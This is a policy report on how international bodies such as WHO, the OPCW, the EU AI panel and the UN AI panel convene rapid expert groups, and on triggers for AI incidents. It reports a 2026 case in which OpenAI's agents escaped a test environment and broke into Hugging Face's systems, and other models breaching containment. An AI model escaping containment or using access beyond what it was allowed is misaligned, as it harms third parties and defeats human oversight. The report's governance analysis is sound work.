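# Rapid-response expert groups in international technology governance: triggers, speed and legitimacy

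## What a rapid-response expert group is

A rapid-response expert group is a small, temporary group of specialists that a permanent international institution convenes between its scheduled meetings to assess one event or development. The best-known example is the Emergency Committee of the World Health Organization (WHO). Its members advise the WHO Director-General on whether an event such as a disease outbreak amounts to an international health emergency (WHO, *Emergencies*, 2019). Institutions that govern technology across borders tend to meet on fixed dates, often once a year, but accidents and technical breakthroughs can happen between meetings. A rapid-response group is one way to get expert judgment to governments before the next meeting.

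Artificial intelligence provided a clear example in 2026. The UN had created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025, with 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity for three years. Under its founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel produces one summary report a year and presents it at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting of governments and other interested parties that lasts at most two days. At the first Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, the panel presented only a preliminary report. A fuller one is planned for 2027, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026), the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems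 of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The second Dialogue will open in New York on 3 May 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). If the panel had spoken only at the Dialogue, governments would have waited 286 days for its view of the incident.

The resolution also lets the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI write thematic briefs, short assessments of a single issue, whenever it thinks them necessary. The panel announced the first, about the Hugging Face breach, on 21 September in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

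The definition first requires that a standing body convene the group. A standing body is a permanent organisation or panel with a mandate, members and a calendar of meetings. Within it, a person or organ called the convening authority has the right to call the group together, and a condition called the trigger starts the procedure. Scientists who publish an open letter within days of an accident may be quicker, and may be right, but they are not a rapid-response expert group because no institution asked for their advice or has to receive it.

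The definition also limits the group to one event or development. A group that goes on to monitor a whole field has become a second standing body. WHO's arrangement is a borderline case because a committee can keep meeting for years. The temporary recommendations that follow from its advice expire after three months, so it meets again at least that often for as long as the emergency lasts.

### Four neighbouring arrangements

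Containing the damage is a job for an operational team. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face's own security staff detected and stopped the intrusion, and had already begun containment when OpenAI's team made contact. An international panel could not have done this, because it has no access to the servers and no staff on call. Chatham House, a London policy institute, uses the similar term "rapid-response teams" more broadly, for cross-border teams of technical experts who would both advise and help with operations. Its models are WHO's outbreak teams and computer incident response teams. Combining advice with operations may suit close allies, and Chatham House would start with them. It suits a body with universal membership less well, because operational work usually requires confidential access to a company's or a state's systems, and experts who have accepted access on those terms will find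 it harder to publish what they saw.

An accident investigation uses logs, wreckage and witnesses to establish what happened and why, which takes considerable time. An expert group takes facts that others have fully or partly established and judges what they mean for decision-makers. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI did this in its thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The brief drew on disclosures by the two companies, an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and wider research. It then set out options from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, but made no recommendations. The panel's mandate likewise covers the synthesis and analysis of existing research. Because the panel depends on other people's investigations, if the investigators saw only part of the evidence, its judgment rests on that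 part too.

Governments can also hold an emergency meeting. Unlike experts serving in a personal capacity, ministers and ambassadors can make commitments on behalf of their states. On the day the panel published its brief, UN Secretary-General António Guterres took note of a call for an international institution able to "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", as dpa-AFX reported in *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. (A capability threshold is a stated level of technical ability that triggers agreed steps, whether or not anyone has been harmed.) Such a meeting would be political, though the governments attending might well want an expert assessment ready when it opened. Chatham House doubts that consensus-driven forums move fast enough to respond to an AI emergency, and values them more for the common language they build beforehand.

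A hotline, such as the one Moscow and Washington set up after the Cuban missile crisis, lets leaders reach each other in an emergency. One side uses it to state a position or to ask the other what is going on. Unlike an expert group, it has no members and produces no findings. A hotline is useful mostly because it is private, whereas an expert group is of little use to governments that don't take part unless they can read its conclusions and check the reasoning.

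### The chain of steps and the three intervals

Every rapid-response expert group is part of the same sequence: event, detection, notification, decision to convene, first meeting, first output, and use by decision-makers. International health law has the most formal version. In a WHO presentation (2023), the sequence begins when WHO detects a signal or a state notifies it of an event. WHO then verifies the report and assesses the risk before considering whether to convene an Emergency Committee. The committee meets and gives its views, the Director-General makes the determination, and WHO publishes a statement of the meeting.

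In practice, the early steps are hard to date, as the 2026 incident shows. OpenAI's agents ran code on Hugging Face's machines between 11 and 13 July, as Avcioglu (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face on the 20th and told the public on the 21st. Hugging Face had already disclosed an intrusion the week before, but OpenAI's announcement added whose models were responsible. The UN panel traces the agents' misconduct inside OpenAI's own training and tests back to May. The event therefore took ten days to reach the public in full if measured from 11 July, or between seven and twelve weeks if measured from May.

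Comparisons between groups therefore need fixed definitions. Three intervals cover the ground:

- Event to notification runs from the start of the event to the day the convening authority learns of it. Where nobody has a duty to report, as with the UN panel, the day of public disclosure has to serve.
- Notification to first meeting takes in any verification, the decision to convene and the choice of members.
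- First meeting to output ends when the group delivers its first finding or piece of advice, even a preliminary one.

This report separates the intervals because different people can shorten them. A standing body can cut the second interval to days by vetting experts in advance, but that doesn't help when a company or government withholds the news for a month. The third interval depends mostly on the members and on how soon they get evidence.

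Public health already measures response in this way. The 7-1-7 target, which *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 metrics for effective detection* applies to Cambodia, allows seven days from the emergence of an outbreak to its detection, one day from detection to notifying the public health authority, and seven more days to complete a set of early response actions. These are targets for field operations, so the last seven days have no direct counterpart in the work of an advisory group, but the method of timing each stage separately still applies. *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response* timed 41 health events in Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda between 2018 and 2022, and found delays at different stages for different diseases. For viral haemorrhagic fevers such as Lassa fever, the median was six days to detection, same-day notification and three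 days to complete the early response, and six of the eleven outbreaks met all three targets. For vaccine-preventable diseases such as measles, median notification was also same-day, but detection took 16 days and the response 31, and none of the ten outbreaks met the full target. The samples are small, but they show a difference between the two groups that does not appear in the median notification times.

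*Did Advances in Global Surveillance and Notification Systems Make a Difference* reconstructs the start of the 2009 influenza pandemic and finds that testing samples from California more urgently and telling the Mexican authorities sooner might have brought the global alert forward by about a week, to 18 April. No committee could have recovered that week by meeting faster. But by 18 April the virus had already spread through Mexico and the United States, helped by Easter travel, and the paper concludes that even the earliest possible recognition would probably not have contained it. A faster alert gives people time to prepare, which is useful but a more modest benefit than prevention.

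No interval covers the final step, when decision-makers use the findings. A government may act on a finding the same day or years later, and often nobody can tell which finding it acted on.

### Why advice needs legitimacy

A group of this kind cannot give orders. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the AI panel states that the panel will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy. WHO's Emergency Committee advises the Director-General, who makes the decisions. Since a government can set the advice aside, the group depends on others' willingness to accept its judgment.

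Political scientists discuss that willingness as a matter of legitimacy. Scharpf (2003) writes in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* that people who regard an institution as legitimate feel obliged to go along with its policies, even against their own interests and even when they could easily avoid the penalty. An expert group has no penalties to impose, so compliance depends almost entirely on this sense of obligation and on how persuasive the evidence is.

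Scharpf distinguishes two sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy is acceptance an institution earns by giving those affected a say or a representative in it. The UN panel has a claim to this because its 40 members come from all five of the UN's regions, with no more than two of any nationality. Output legitimacy is acceptance earned through correct and useful results. For example, Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, credits the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which replaced a patchwork of national rules with a common framework, with contributing to a dramatic fall in accident rates. Such a record gives governments a reason to heed an organisation regardless of who sits on its committees.

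Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, argued that this pair leaves out what happens in between. She called the missing kind throughput legitimacy, for which process legitimacy is a plainer name. It is acceptance earned because the procedure is open, fair and accountable. WHO seeks it by publishing the names and job titles of Emergency Committee members and advisers, and any potential conflicts of interest. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, criticize the UN panel's process. They ask why the panel chose this incident over all the others it could have taken up first, and they object to the opacity of its structure. Both complaints would stand even if the whole brief were accurate, which is a good reason to treat process separately from output. Schmidt also counts efficiency among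 the marks of a sound process, so a group that is needlessly slow fails on process as well as on results.

Both scholars had the European Union in mind, which makes binding law. Their terms fit an advisory group more loosely, because nobody elects its members and "those affected" will usually mean countries or communities rather than voters. But Scharpf's point that the need for legitimacy grows with the interests at stake applies well to advisory groups. A group that asks for more research needs rather little legitimacy. Advice to restrict travel or halt the training of an AI model will cost some people a great deal of money, and they will look for faults in the group's membership and procedure.

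Scrutiny matters just as much when an expert group has no formal power. Villarreal (2022) observed that the Emergency Committee has no final say but that its views had always prevailed until then, and asked whether democratic principles play any role in its work. A group can also fail in the opposite way, by becoming irrelevant. Tony Oweke, who formerly negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, warned in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that scientific panels wither when their credibility with scientists and their standing with governments fall out of balance. There is disagreement about whether working fast makes that balance harder to keep.

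### The bodies that recur

Most of the practical experience with such groups, and most of the current proposals for AI, involve six institutions or sets of panels.

| Body | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| World Health Organization (WHO) | The UN's health agency; its Director-General convenes Emergency Committees and declares international health emergencies |
| Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | Oversees the treaty that bans chemical weapons, through inspections and inquiries into alleged use |
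| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | The UN agency that sets common standards for international civil aviation |
| Assessment panels of the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty | Advise the treaty's member states on the ozone layer, the effects of its depletion and substitutes for the chemicals that damage it |
| EU scientific panel | Independent experts who advise the EU's AI Office and can send it a qualified alert, a formal warning about a general-purpose AI model |
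| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (UN AI panel) | Assesses the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI in a yearly report and in thematic briefs |

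## The mandate: who may convene the group, for what and for how long

A standing body can act between its sessions only if somebody already has the right to call experts together. That right comes from a mandate set by states or a parent organisation. The mandate specifies who convenes the group and at whose request, what the group may examine, who receives its findings, when it ends and who reviews the arrangement. If the mandate leaves any of this open, people must settle it during the emergency, when the governments or companies involved already have a view on what the answer should be.

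These clauses differ across four sets of rules. The *International Health Regulations (2005)*, the binding rules on the international spread of disease, govern WHO's Emergency Committee. The OPCW's *Terms of Reference of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2011) cover the temporary working groups that advise on the science of chemical weapons. UN General Assembly resolution 79/325 set up the UN AI panel. The AI Act sets out the tasks of the EU's scientific panel, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out its procedure.

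| Arrangement | Who starts the work | Who receives the result | What ends it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WHO Emergency Committee | The Director-General | The Director-General, who then decides | The Director-General declares the emergency over |
| OPCW temporary working group | The Director-General, after consulting the Scientific Advisory Board | The Board's chair, with a copy to the Director-General | A time limit in the group's own mandate |
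| Qualified alert by the EU scientific panel | Members of the panel; a majority must adopt the alert | The AI Office | The AI Office closes the alert or opens measures |
| Thematic brief by the UN AI panel | The panel itself | Nobody in particular | Publication |

### Who convenes, and at whose request

In health, WHO's Director-General convenes the expert committee, chooses its members, and supplies its agenda and information. Members can attend by telephone or video. The committee gives its views "at the request of the Director-General" and cannot convene itself. This saves time, since nobody has to arrange a vote before the experts can start, but it also means that a cautious or badly advised Director-General can keep them from meeting at all.

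An emergency declaration can cost a country trade and tourism, so the affected government has a reason to press for delay, but the Regulations limit how much time it can gain. Article 12, reproduced with the 2024 amendments in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), requires a Director-General who believes an emergency is occurring to consult the affected state first. If the two agree, the Director-General asks the committee only what to recommend. If they disagree after 48 hours, the committee also gives its view on whether there is an emergency. The state can put its case to the committee, whose members should include at least one expert it nominated, but it "may not seek a postponement" of the meeting. A mandate for AI incidents could copy this provision and apply it to both the state and the company that developed the model, since both would have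 reasons to ask for more time.

The OPCW's Director-General also decides, but "in consultation with members of the Board", the organisation's Scientific Advisory Board of 25 experts. A Board member must chair each working group, which ties the group to the standing body. Convening takes longer than in health, because the chair must give the group's members at least 15 days' written notice of a meeting. The Board normally gets 30 days, but the rules allow less "if an emergency meeting is required", an exception they do not make for working groups. The Director-General can also call an ad hoc meeting of the Board, alone or at the request of the member states' Executive Council or their full Conference. After a sudden event, the whole Board would therefore be quicker to convene than a small working group.

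The UN AI panel can act without a request. It can set up working groups "as needed", consult outside experts informally and write thematic briefs "as it deems necessary". The resolution gives neither the Secretary-General nor any government the right to order a brief or to stop one. According to the UN's FAQ, the secretariat does not direct the panel's scientific work, and the findings need no UN approval. This independence is valuable when a powerful state would prefer that no brief be written. But the resolution does not mention incidents, and it sets no procedure or deadline for the panel's 40 members to decide that an event deserves a brief.

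The resolution is also ambiguous about when briefs may be published. It describes the panel's output as "one annual policy-relevant but non-prescriptive summary report including thematic briefs". Read literally, this could mean that the briefs are part of the yearly report and published with it. The FAQ treats them as separate products, and the panel has acted on that reading. This seems sensible, since the panel may decide when a brief is necessary. Still, a government that disliked an early brief could cite the word "including" to object to it. The Assembly could remove the doubt by adding "at any time".

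When the experts decide and the body is large, somebody also has to organise agreement. When one official decides, the group depends on that person having the courage to convene it. A mandate can reduce both problems by letting the official convene the group alone but requiring them to do so when a fixed share of the experts ask. None of the four texts does both. The EU rules come closest. A third of the scientific panel can authorise a member to ask for company documents, and three members can ask the chair to arrange a hearing, but the recipient does not have to agree to either request.

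### Drawing the scope

WHO's committee answers three questions: whether an event is an international health emergency, whether an existing emergency is over, and what temporary recommendations should apply. Experts can answer questions like these in a single meeting, but a yes-or-no answer doesn't show how serious the situation is. The 2024 amendments partly address this by adding a higher level, the "pandemic emergency". It applies to a communicable disease that is spreading widely, or at high risk of doing so, and that meets further criteria on strained health systems and disruption.

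The OPCW takes a looser approach. Its Director-General must give each working group a mandate that states "the specific issue to be addressed", but how specific that is depends on who writes it. One working group's issue was AI as a whole, so far as it concerned the organisation. The group, whose final report is the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), split into four subgroups and covered topics as different as automated laboratories, the handling of states' chemical declarations, a chatbot and virtual-reality training for inspectors. Such breadth may suit a survey, but a group that has two weeks to assess one accident needs a question that can be stated in a sentence or two.

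The General Assembly limited the UN panel's activities to "the non-military domain". This keeps the panel out of the subject on which states are least willing to share information, and it probably made the resolution easier to agree on. But the limit will be awkward to apply after an incident. The same model can write software for a bank and for a defence ministry, and in the first days of a cyberattack investigators may not know whether a military unit was behind it. Under the resolution, nobody has the job of deciding such cases. A more practical clause would let the group assess the civilian effects of any event and leave military systems and operations out of its report.

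The AI Act defines scope by risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 90*, the scientific panel may send a qualified alert where it "has reason to suspect" that a general-purpose AI model (one that can serve many different tasks) poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". It may also send one where it has reason to suspect that the model meets the Act's conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk, which depend mainly on its capabilities. This low standard of proof is right for a warning, because to prove the danger first, the panel would often need the very documents that an alert is supposed to help the AI Office obtain. The words "concrete" and "identifiable" keep general worries about AI out of the procedure.

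### Who receives the result, and what they must do with it

Advice that has no named recipient is easy to ignore. In health, the recipient is the Director-General, who also "shall make the final determination". The Director-General may overrule the experts but cannot conceal it, because he or she must send states the committee's views and the list of its members when announcing the decision, and must then make the information public.

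At the OPCW, a working group reports to the Board's chair and sends the Director-General a copy. The Board reviews the report, forwards its comments, and then attaches the report to its own annual report "without modification". Peers can therefore criticise a group's findings without rewriting them. The review adds time, but the Director-General already has the text, so urgent findings don't have to wait for it. Any AI body that wants both speed and a second opinion could use this arrangement.

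The EU's qualified alert has the most detailed procedure. Members of the scientific panel may decide to prepare an alert "at any time" and "on their own initiative", and a simple majority of all members must adopt it. The Commission appointed 60 experts on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), so an alert needs 31 votes. The panel's rules of procedure must also provide for a silence procedure, in which a proposal normally passes if nobody objects by a deadline. This could spare the panel a meeting. The alert must give a contact point at the company, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons, and it goes to the AI Office through a secure interface.

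The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers to demand information from the company, evaluate the model or request measures to reduce the risk. Before it takes any of these steps, it must inform the AI Board, where the member states sit. If it goes ahead, the panel's secretariat appoints one member as rapporteur and two as contributors to advise on the measures. If the AI Office decides to take none of these steps, it "shall close the qualified alert".

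A vote by the panel automatically triggers a decision, but the Commission has discretion over whether to investigate. Under the European Commission's *Recital 163*, in the preamble to the AI Act, alerts "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations", but recitals do not create duties by themselves, and under Article 90 the Commission "may exercise" its powers. This is a reasonable division of labour between experts and a public authority, as long as the authority has to decide promptly and explain itself. The regulation does not fully ensure either. The two weeks for a decision run from receipt of the "complete" alert, and whenever the AI Office asks for more information, the alert counts as incomplete until the panel supplies it. The regulation sets no limit on how often the Office may ask. The Office must give reasons when it rejects the panel's request for company documents, but the regulation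 does not require it to do so when it closes an alert.

The EU panel's early months suggest that its formal route, the qualified alert, may be rarely used. The AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal information requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October. Since then, its members have contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which models escaped control, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The questions covered every case in which a model had breached containment, any effects in the EU, and what each company had changed since. The Commission's account mentions no qualified alert. There was less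 need for one because the AI Office was already asking questions. The procedure will matter more when the experts see a danger that the Office doesn't, but it has not yet been publicly tested in such a case.

The UN panel's mandate does not require anyone to respond to the panel, even though the FAQ describes it as an early-warning system. In addition to the annual report, the panel's co-chairs may brief the General Assembly up to twice a year "to hear views". The Assembly could fix this gap by asking the Secretary-General to publish a reply to each urgent brief within, say, 30 days, which would not commit any state to anything.

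### When the group ends, who reviews it and who pays

Temporary recommendations under WHO's rules expire after three months. The Director-General can extend them before then by up to three months at a time, after seeking the committee's views, but not beyond the second annual World Health Assembly after the emergency was declared. The measures therefore lapse unless the Director-General consults the experts again and extends them. States where the event occurred can also propose ending the emergency and argue for it before the committee.

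WHO's *Mpox IHR Emergency Committee 2024* records the full cycle of an emergency. The committee first met on 14 August 2024, and the Director-General declared an emergency that day and issued recommendations five days later. After four more meetings and three updated sets of recommendations, he ended the emergency on 5 September 2025, well before the outer limit.

The International Health Regulations do not specify how long WHO's standing recommendations, which deal with longer-lasting risks, remain in force (ASIL Insights, 2024). The Director-General set end dates for those on COVID-19 and mpox, but without an expiry clause, a successor could decline to do so.

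Each OPCW working group's mandate must state "the time limit within which the working group must report", which is often two years, according to Hotchkiss and Clapham. The AI group, which the Director-General created on the Board's recommendation, began its mandate on 1 January 2025 (OPCW, 2025) and published its final report in March 2026. Fifteen months is short by that standard but far too long for an incident. Apart from the notice period for meetings, nothing in the rules prevents a mandate of two or three weeks. The AI group concluded that "no single, time-limited assessment can remain sufficient" and recommended that the OPCW keep watch through staff assessments, expert meetings or small focus groups of the Board. The standing body can do this monitoring and convene a new group with a new question when something happens.

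WHO and the EU assign the separate job of reviewing the arrangement to different people. WHO's Review Committee advises on how the Regulations work, with the Health Assembly above it. The Director-General draws its members largely from the roster used for the Emergency Committee, so some may judge colleagues, but a member who disagrees can attach a dissenting report. The EU's panel reviews its own rules of procedure at least every two years, in agreement with its secretariat. That may catch practical problems, but it leaves people who work with the AI Office to judge the largest question, whether the Office takes alerts seriously.

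The General Assembly "may" decide whether to continue the UN AI panel's terms of reference during a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that called for the panel. The United Nations expects that review in 2027, before the first members finish the three-year terms they began in February 2026. Supporters of urgent briefs could then try to write a procedure for them into the mandate, while opponents could try to remove the panel's power to issue them. The risk of losing that power may make the panel more hesitant to criticise a large state.

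A group with a broad mandate may still lack the money to use it. The UN panel's secretariat has to work "within existing resources", and the resolution encourages voluntary contributions from states, companies and foundations, which must disclose them. At the OPCW, the EU and the United States paid for the AI group's activities, and China hosted its second meeting. The EU pays its panel members for tasks that the AI Office requests, but the regulation provides no pay for alerts they prepare on their own initiative. A small reserve fund, open to whoever has the right to convene the group, would remove one reason to hesitate.

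### The Emergency Platform that states declined

The UN has already sought a much broader convening power. *Strengthening the International Response to Complex Global Shocks*, a policy brief published by Secretary-General António Guterres in March 2023, proposed an "Emergency Platform", a set of procedures for bringing together governments, UN agencies, development banks, companies and experts when a crisis hit many countries and sectors at once. The examples included pandemics and large-scale disruption in cyberspace. Guterres asked the General Assembly for standing authority to convene the platform without a fresh decision by states each time. He would first consult the presidents of the General Assembly and the Security Council, among others, and each platform would last for a limited period.

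Governments objected on two main grounds. Some feared for their sovereignty, since the Secretary-General could treat events on a state's territory as a global shock and rally outsiders to respond. Others disliked automatic activation because it would move the decision from member states to an official. The promised consultations did not resolve these objections, because the Secretary-General would have to consult states but would not need their consent.

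The Pact for the Future, which world leaders adopted in September 2024, kept the Secretary-General's role in bringing states together in a crisis but did not create the platform or the standing authority. It also asked him to consider ways to strengthen the UN's response to complex global shocks, within his existing authority and in consultation with member states.

States have nonetheless given WHO's Director-General a power that looks similar: he can convene experts and declare an emergency even if the affected government objects. Governments agreed to this in 2005, with the SARS epidemic of 2003 still in mind. The power is also much narrower than that of the Emergency Platform, which would have covered almost any kind of crisis and mobilised governments and money. It covers one field, the Regulations set criteria for its use, the committee consists of experts, and the recommendations are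 not binding and soon expire. A proposal for AI that asks only for the right to convene experts on a defined kind of incident therefore has a better chance than the platform had, although no government has recently experienced an AI disaster on the scale of SARS.

### Who could convene for AI now

The UN AI panel can assess an incident but cannot summon governments or demand evidence. The EU's AI Office can demand evidence, but it acts only for the EU and looks for risks there. A range of other arrangements bring officials into contact without giving anyone a clear right to convene independent experts.

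The most technical of these is the network of government institutes that test advanced AI models. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States as founding members. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members compare methods and run joint tests, so they have people who could examine an incident quickly. But the network is not based on a treaty and has no powers of its own over companies. Any access its members have comes from national law or agreements with developers. China was not a founding member, which limits how far the network's findings could count as shared international ones.

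After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could help the two governments, whose companies build most of the leading models, notify each other of incidents sooner. However, it does not give anyone the authority to convene experts, and other countries would learn only what the two chose to share. An agreement that either side may request a joint technical assessment would bring the channel closer to a convening power.

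Proposals for wider arrangements are multiplying. In November 2026 a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, called for a multilateral framework on AI risk. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported on an open letter asking EU leaders to support it. The newsletter also reported a warning from Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, that incidents such as the Hugging Face breach often cross borders and are likely to recur. She said Brussels was pursuing global rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN. However, a call for a framework does not give anyone the right to convene a group, and states would still have to agree on each of the clauses above.

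The UN panel may already establish working groups "as needed", so without any new agreement it could create one before the next incident, give its chair the right to convene it and set a date for the first draft. The panel would then not have to begin its response by deciding who should do the work. The group would still have to stay out of military matters and rely on evidence that others chose to share.

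## Triggers based on incidents

Once a standing body has settled who may convene a group, it needs rules for when. Automatic triggers require the body to act as soon as a stated condition holds, while discretionary triggers let the convening authority assess the event and decide. The condition can be an incident that has already happened or a new technical ability that has not yet harmed anyone. Incident triggers have been used for longer, and the best-tested one is in public health.

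### How countries decide what to report to WHO

Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations is a decision chart that fits on one page. When a possible emergency comes to light, officials in the affected country answer four questions:

- Is the public health impact of the event serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

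If the answer to any two of the questions is yes, the country must notify WHO. The chart sets no minimum number of cases or deaths, so it can require notification while an outbreak is still small. Three patients with an unfamiliar pneumonia in a busy port would probably count as both unusual and a risk to other countries, so the country would have to notify WHO.

Officials must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by the wild virus or human influenza of a new subtype, without going through the questions. For other diseases the annex names, such as cholera, yellow fever and Ebola, they must always work through the chart but need not notify if fewer than two answers are yes. Officials don't have to establish the cause before they notify. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, took the same approach to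 AI incidents, whose cause is often unclear for weeks.

National authorities have 48 hours to assess an urgent report and another 24 hours to notify WHO if the event qualifies. If WHO hears of an event from another source and asks about it, the country has 24 hours to give a first reply. If countries meet these deadlines, WHO should know about a qualifying event within three days of the report reaching national officials. The deadlines do not cover the time a local clinic takes to notice that something is wrong.

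Annex 2 obliges a country to notify WHO, but it does not oblige WHO's Director-General to convene an Emergency Committee, and WHO deals with most notified events without one. The international health system therefore combines a low, automatic threshold for sharing information with a discretionary decision about whether to convene experts. Annex 2's questions also leave room for judgment, and countries have not answered them consistently.

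The "pandemic emergency", the higher level from the 2024 amendments, has its own four conditions. The disease must be spreading widely to and within several countries, exceeding the capacity of their health systems, and causing substantial social or economic disruption. It must also call for rapid, fair and more closely coordinated international action that involves whole governments and societies. For each of the first three conditions, a high risk is enough, so the Director-General does not have to wait for it to occur.

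The Director-General does not need this level to convene the committee. In 2018, by contrast, UN humanitarian agencies replaced a three-level system with a single decision on whether to "scale up" their response. They weigh the scale, urgency and complexity of a crisis, the capacity to deal with it and the risk of failure. The two approaches are compatible, because levels are useful when a group reports to governments, while the decision to convene the group has to be a yes or a no.

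### A flowchart for AI incidents

Nothing like Annex 2 exists for AI, but Gomez and colleagues at Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce and The Future Society, a think tank, published a proposal for one in April 2026. They drew 27 possible criteria from AI law, databases of AI incidents and the rules of other fields, including health, finance, cybersecurity and nuclear safety, and kept eight. They dropped the intentions of whoever was behind an incident, because assessors rarely know them early on and don't need them to decide whether other countries should be involved.

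An assessor works down the list and reaches one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means an international response is needed, "alert" means informing other countries or offering them support, and "discard" means no international action.

1. Was AI a causal factor? If not, discard.
2. Is the system in scope? If not, discard.
3. Does one of three immediate conditions apply? If so, escalate.
4. Is the incident part of a pattern? If so, assess the related incidents together.
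5. Has harm of a recognised kind reached level 4 ("severe") or 5 ("catastrophic") on a five-level scale? If so, escalate.
6. Is harm crossing borders in a way that needs international coordination? If so, escalate, or alert in milder cases.
7. Does permanent harm in one country have consequences for others? If so, escalate.
8. Was it a near miss that could happen again elsewhere? If so, alert. If not, discard.

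Gomez and colleagues wrote this for international coordination in general, and convening an expert group is only one possible response. For a standing body, the natural reading is that "escalate" should lead to convening a group and "alert" should lead to assigning someone to review the event.

Criterion 3 does the same job as the four always-notifiable diseases. It applies when a model has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, when somebody has copied out the weights of a dangerous model (the numbers that make up the trained system) and nobody has confirmed that the copy is contained, or when the developer lacks a confirmed ability to correct the system or shut it down. Gomez and Machado explain in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that these cases leave little time to intervene and that no single party can see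 the whole path from the danger to the harm. Waiting for proof of harm would use up that time.

Criterion 4 groups incidents that have a common cause. The cause may be technical, such as a shared model or dataset; contextual, such as the same kind of chatbot serving the same kind of user; or a capability, where similar behaviour appears independently in different models. The assessor looks back about 30 days for a technical cause, 60 for a contextual one and 90 for a capability, on the theory that it takes longer to notice a pattern across several companies.

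Under criterion 6, confirmed harm in two or more countries is enough to escalate. If harm is still spreading along a path that crosses borders, the assessor escalates when containment needs action abroad or the harm is irreversible, and otherwise issues an alert. The assessor must also judge whether the affected country can cope on its own, but nobody has the data to do so. In health, by contrast, countries report on 15 capacities every year, so WHO has at least a self-assessment before an outbreak starts.

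For criterion 7, the framework uses a number, *D*, for the share of the original state of affairs that nobody can restore, from 0 for full recovery to 1 for none. The assessor estimates *D* at four stages: halting the harmful process, regaining control of the system, repairing the technology and repairing the damage to society. If nobody can regain control, *D* is 1 at that stage and every later one. Since early estimates are poor, the assessor uses the highest value that fits the first reports and revises it later. Gomez and colleagues take from environmental economics the reasoning that it is worth keeping options open when damage may be permanent and better information is coming. This reasoning is sound but incomplete, because a rule that starts from the worst case will raise more false alarms.

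### The test on ten incidents

The researchers looked for weaknesses in the framework by running it on ten documented incidents and then varying details of each, such as the number of countries affected, to find the point at which the result would change. The result was escalation for five incidents, an alert for two and a discard for three.

| Incident | Outcome | What decided it |
| --- | --- | --- |
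| State-backed hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage against infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | Severity |
| Users of xAI's Grok made sexualised images of real people, including minors, without consent | Escalate | Harm in at least 12 jurisdictions |
| Researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
| Chatbot users showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking | Escalate | Irreversible harm across borders |
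| An AI agent published an attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code | Alert | Hazard that could grow |
| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged ricin plot | Discard | No confirmed role for AI |
| Israeli forces reportedly used AI to select targets in Gaza | Discard | Military use |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting in Canada | Discard | AI did not cause the event |
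| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign with AI-made news | Escalate | Combined severity |
| A linked Russian network planted propaganda for AI models to learn from | Escalate | Combined severity |

Some of these outcomes don't follow from the written rules. Under criterion 2, the framework excludes no field, yet in the test the researchers discard the targeting systems case as military. They estimate that case at level 5, the highest in the set, so under their own rule it should have escalated. In the ricin case, nobody knew whether AI had played a part. The rule for low confidence is to keep the incident open and look for evidence, but the researchers discard it, then wonder whether the framework needs a "hold for investigation" status. It does, and a standing body should settle how to treat military incidents and unconfirmed AI involvement before it adopts anything similar.

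The deepfake case is the least clear. In one passage of the paper, it passes the severity test once the images are counted together. Elsewhere, the combined score is only 3, and the case escalates because the harm had reached so many jurisdictions. This inconsistency suggests that tired officials working out of hours would also struggle to apply the scale consistently.

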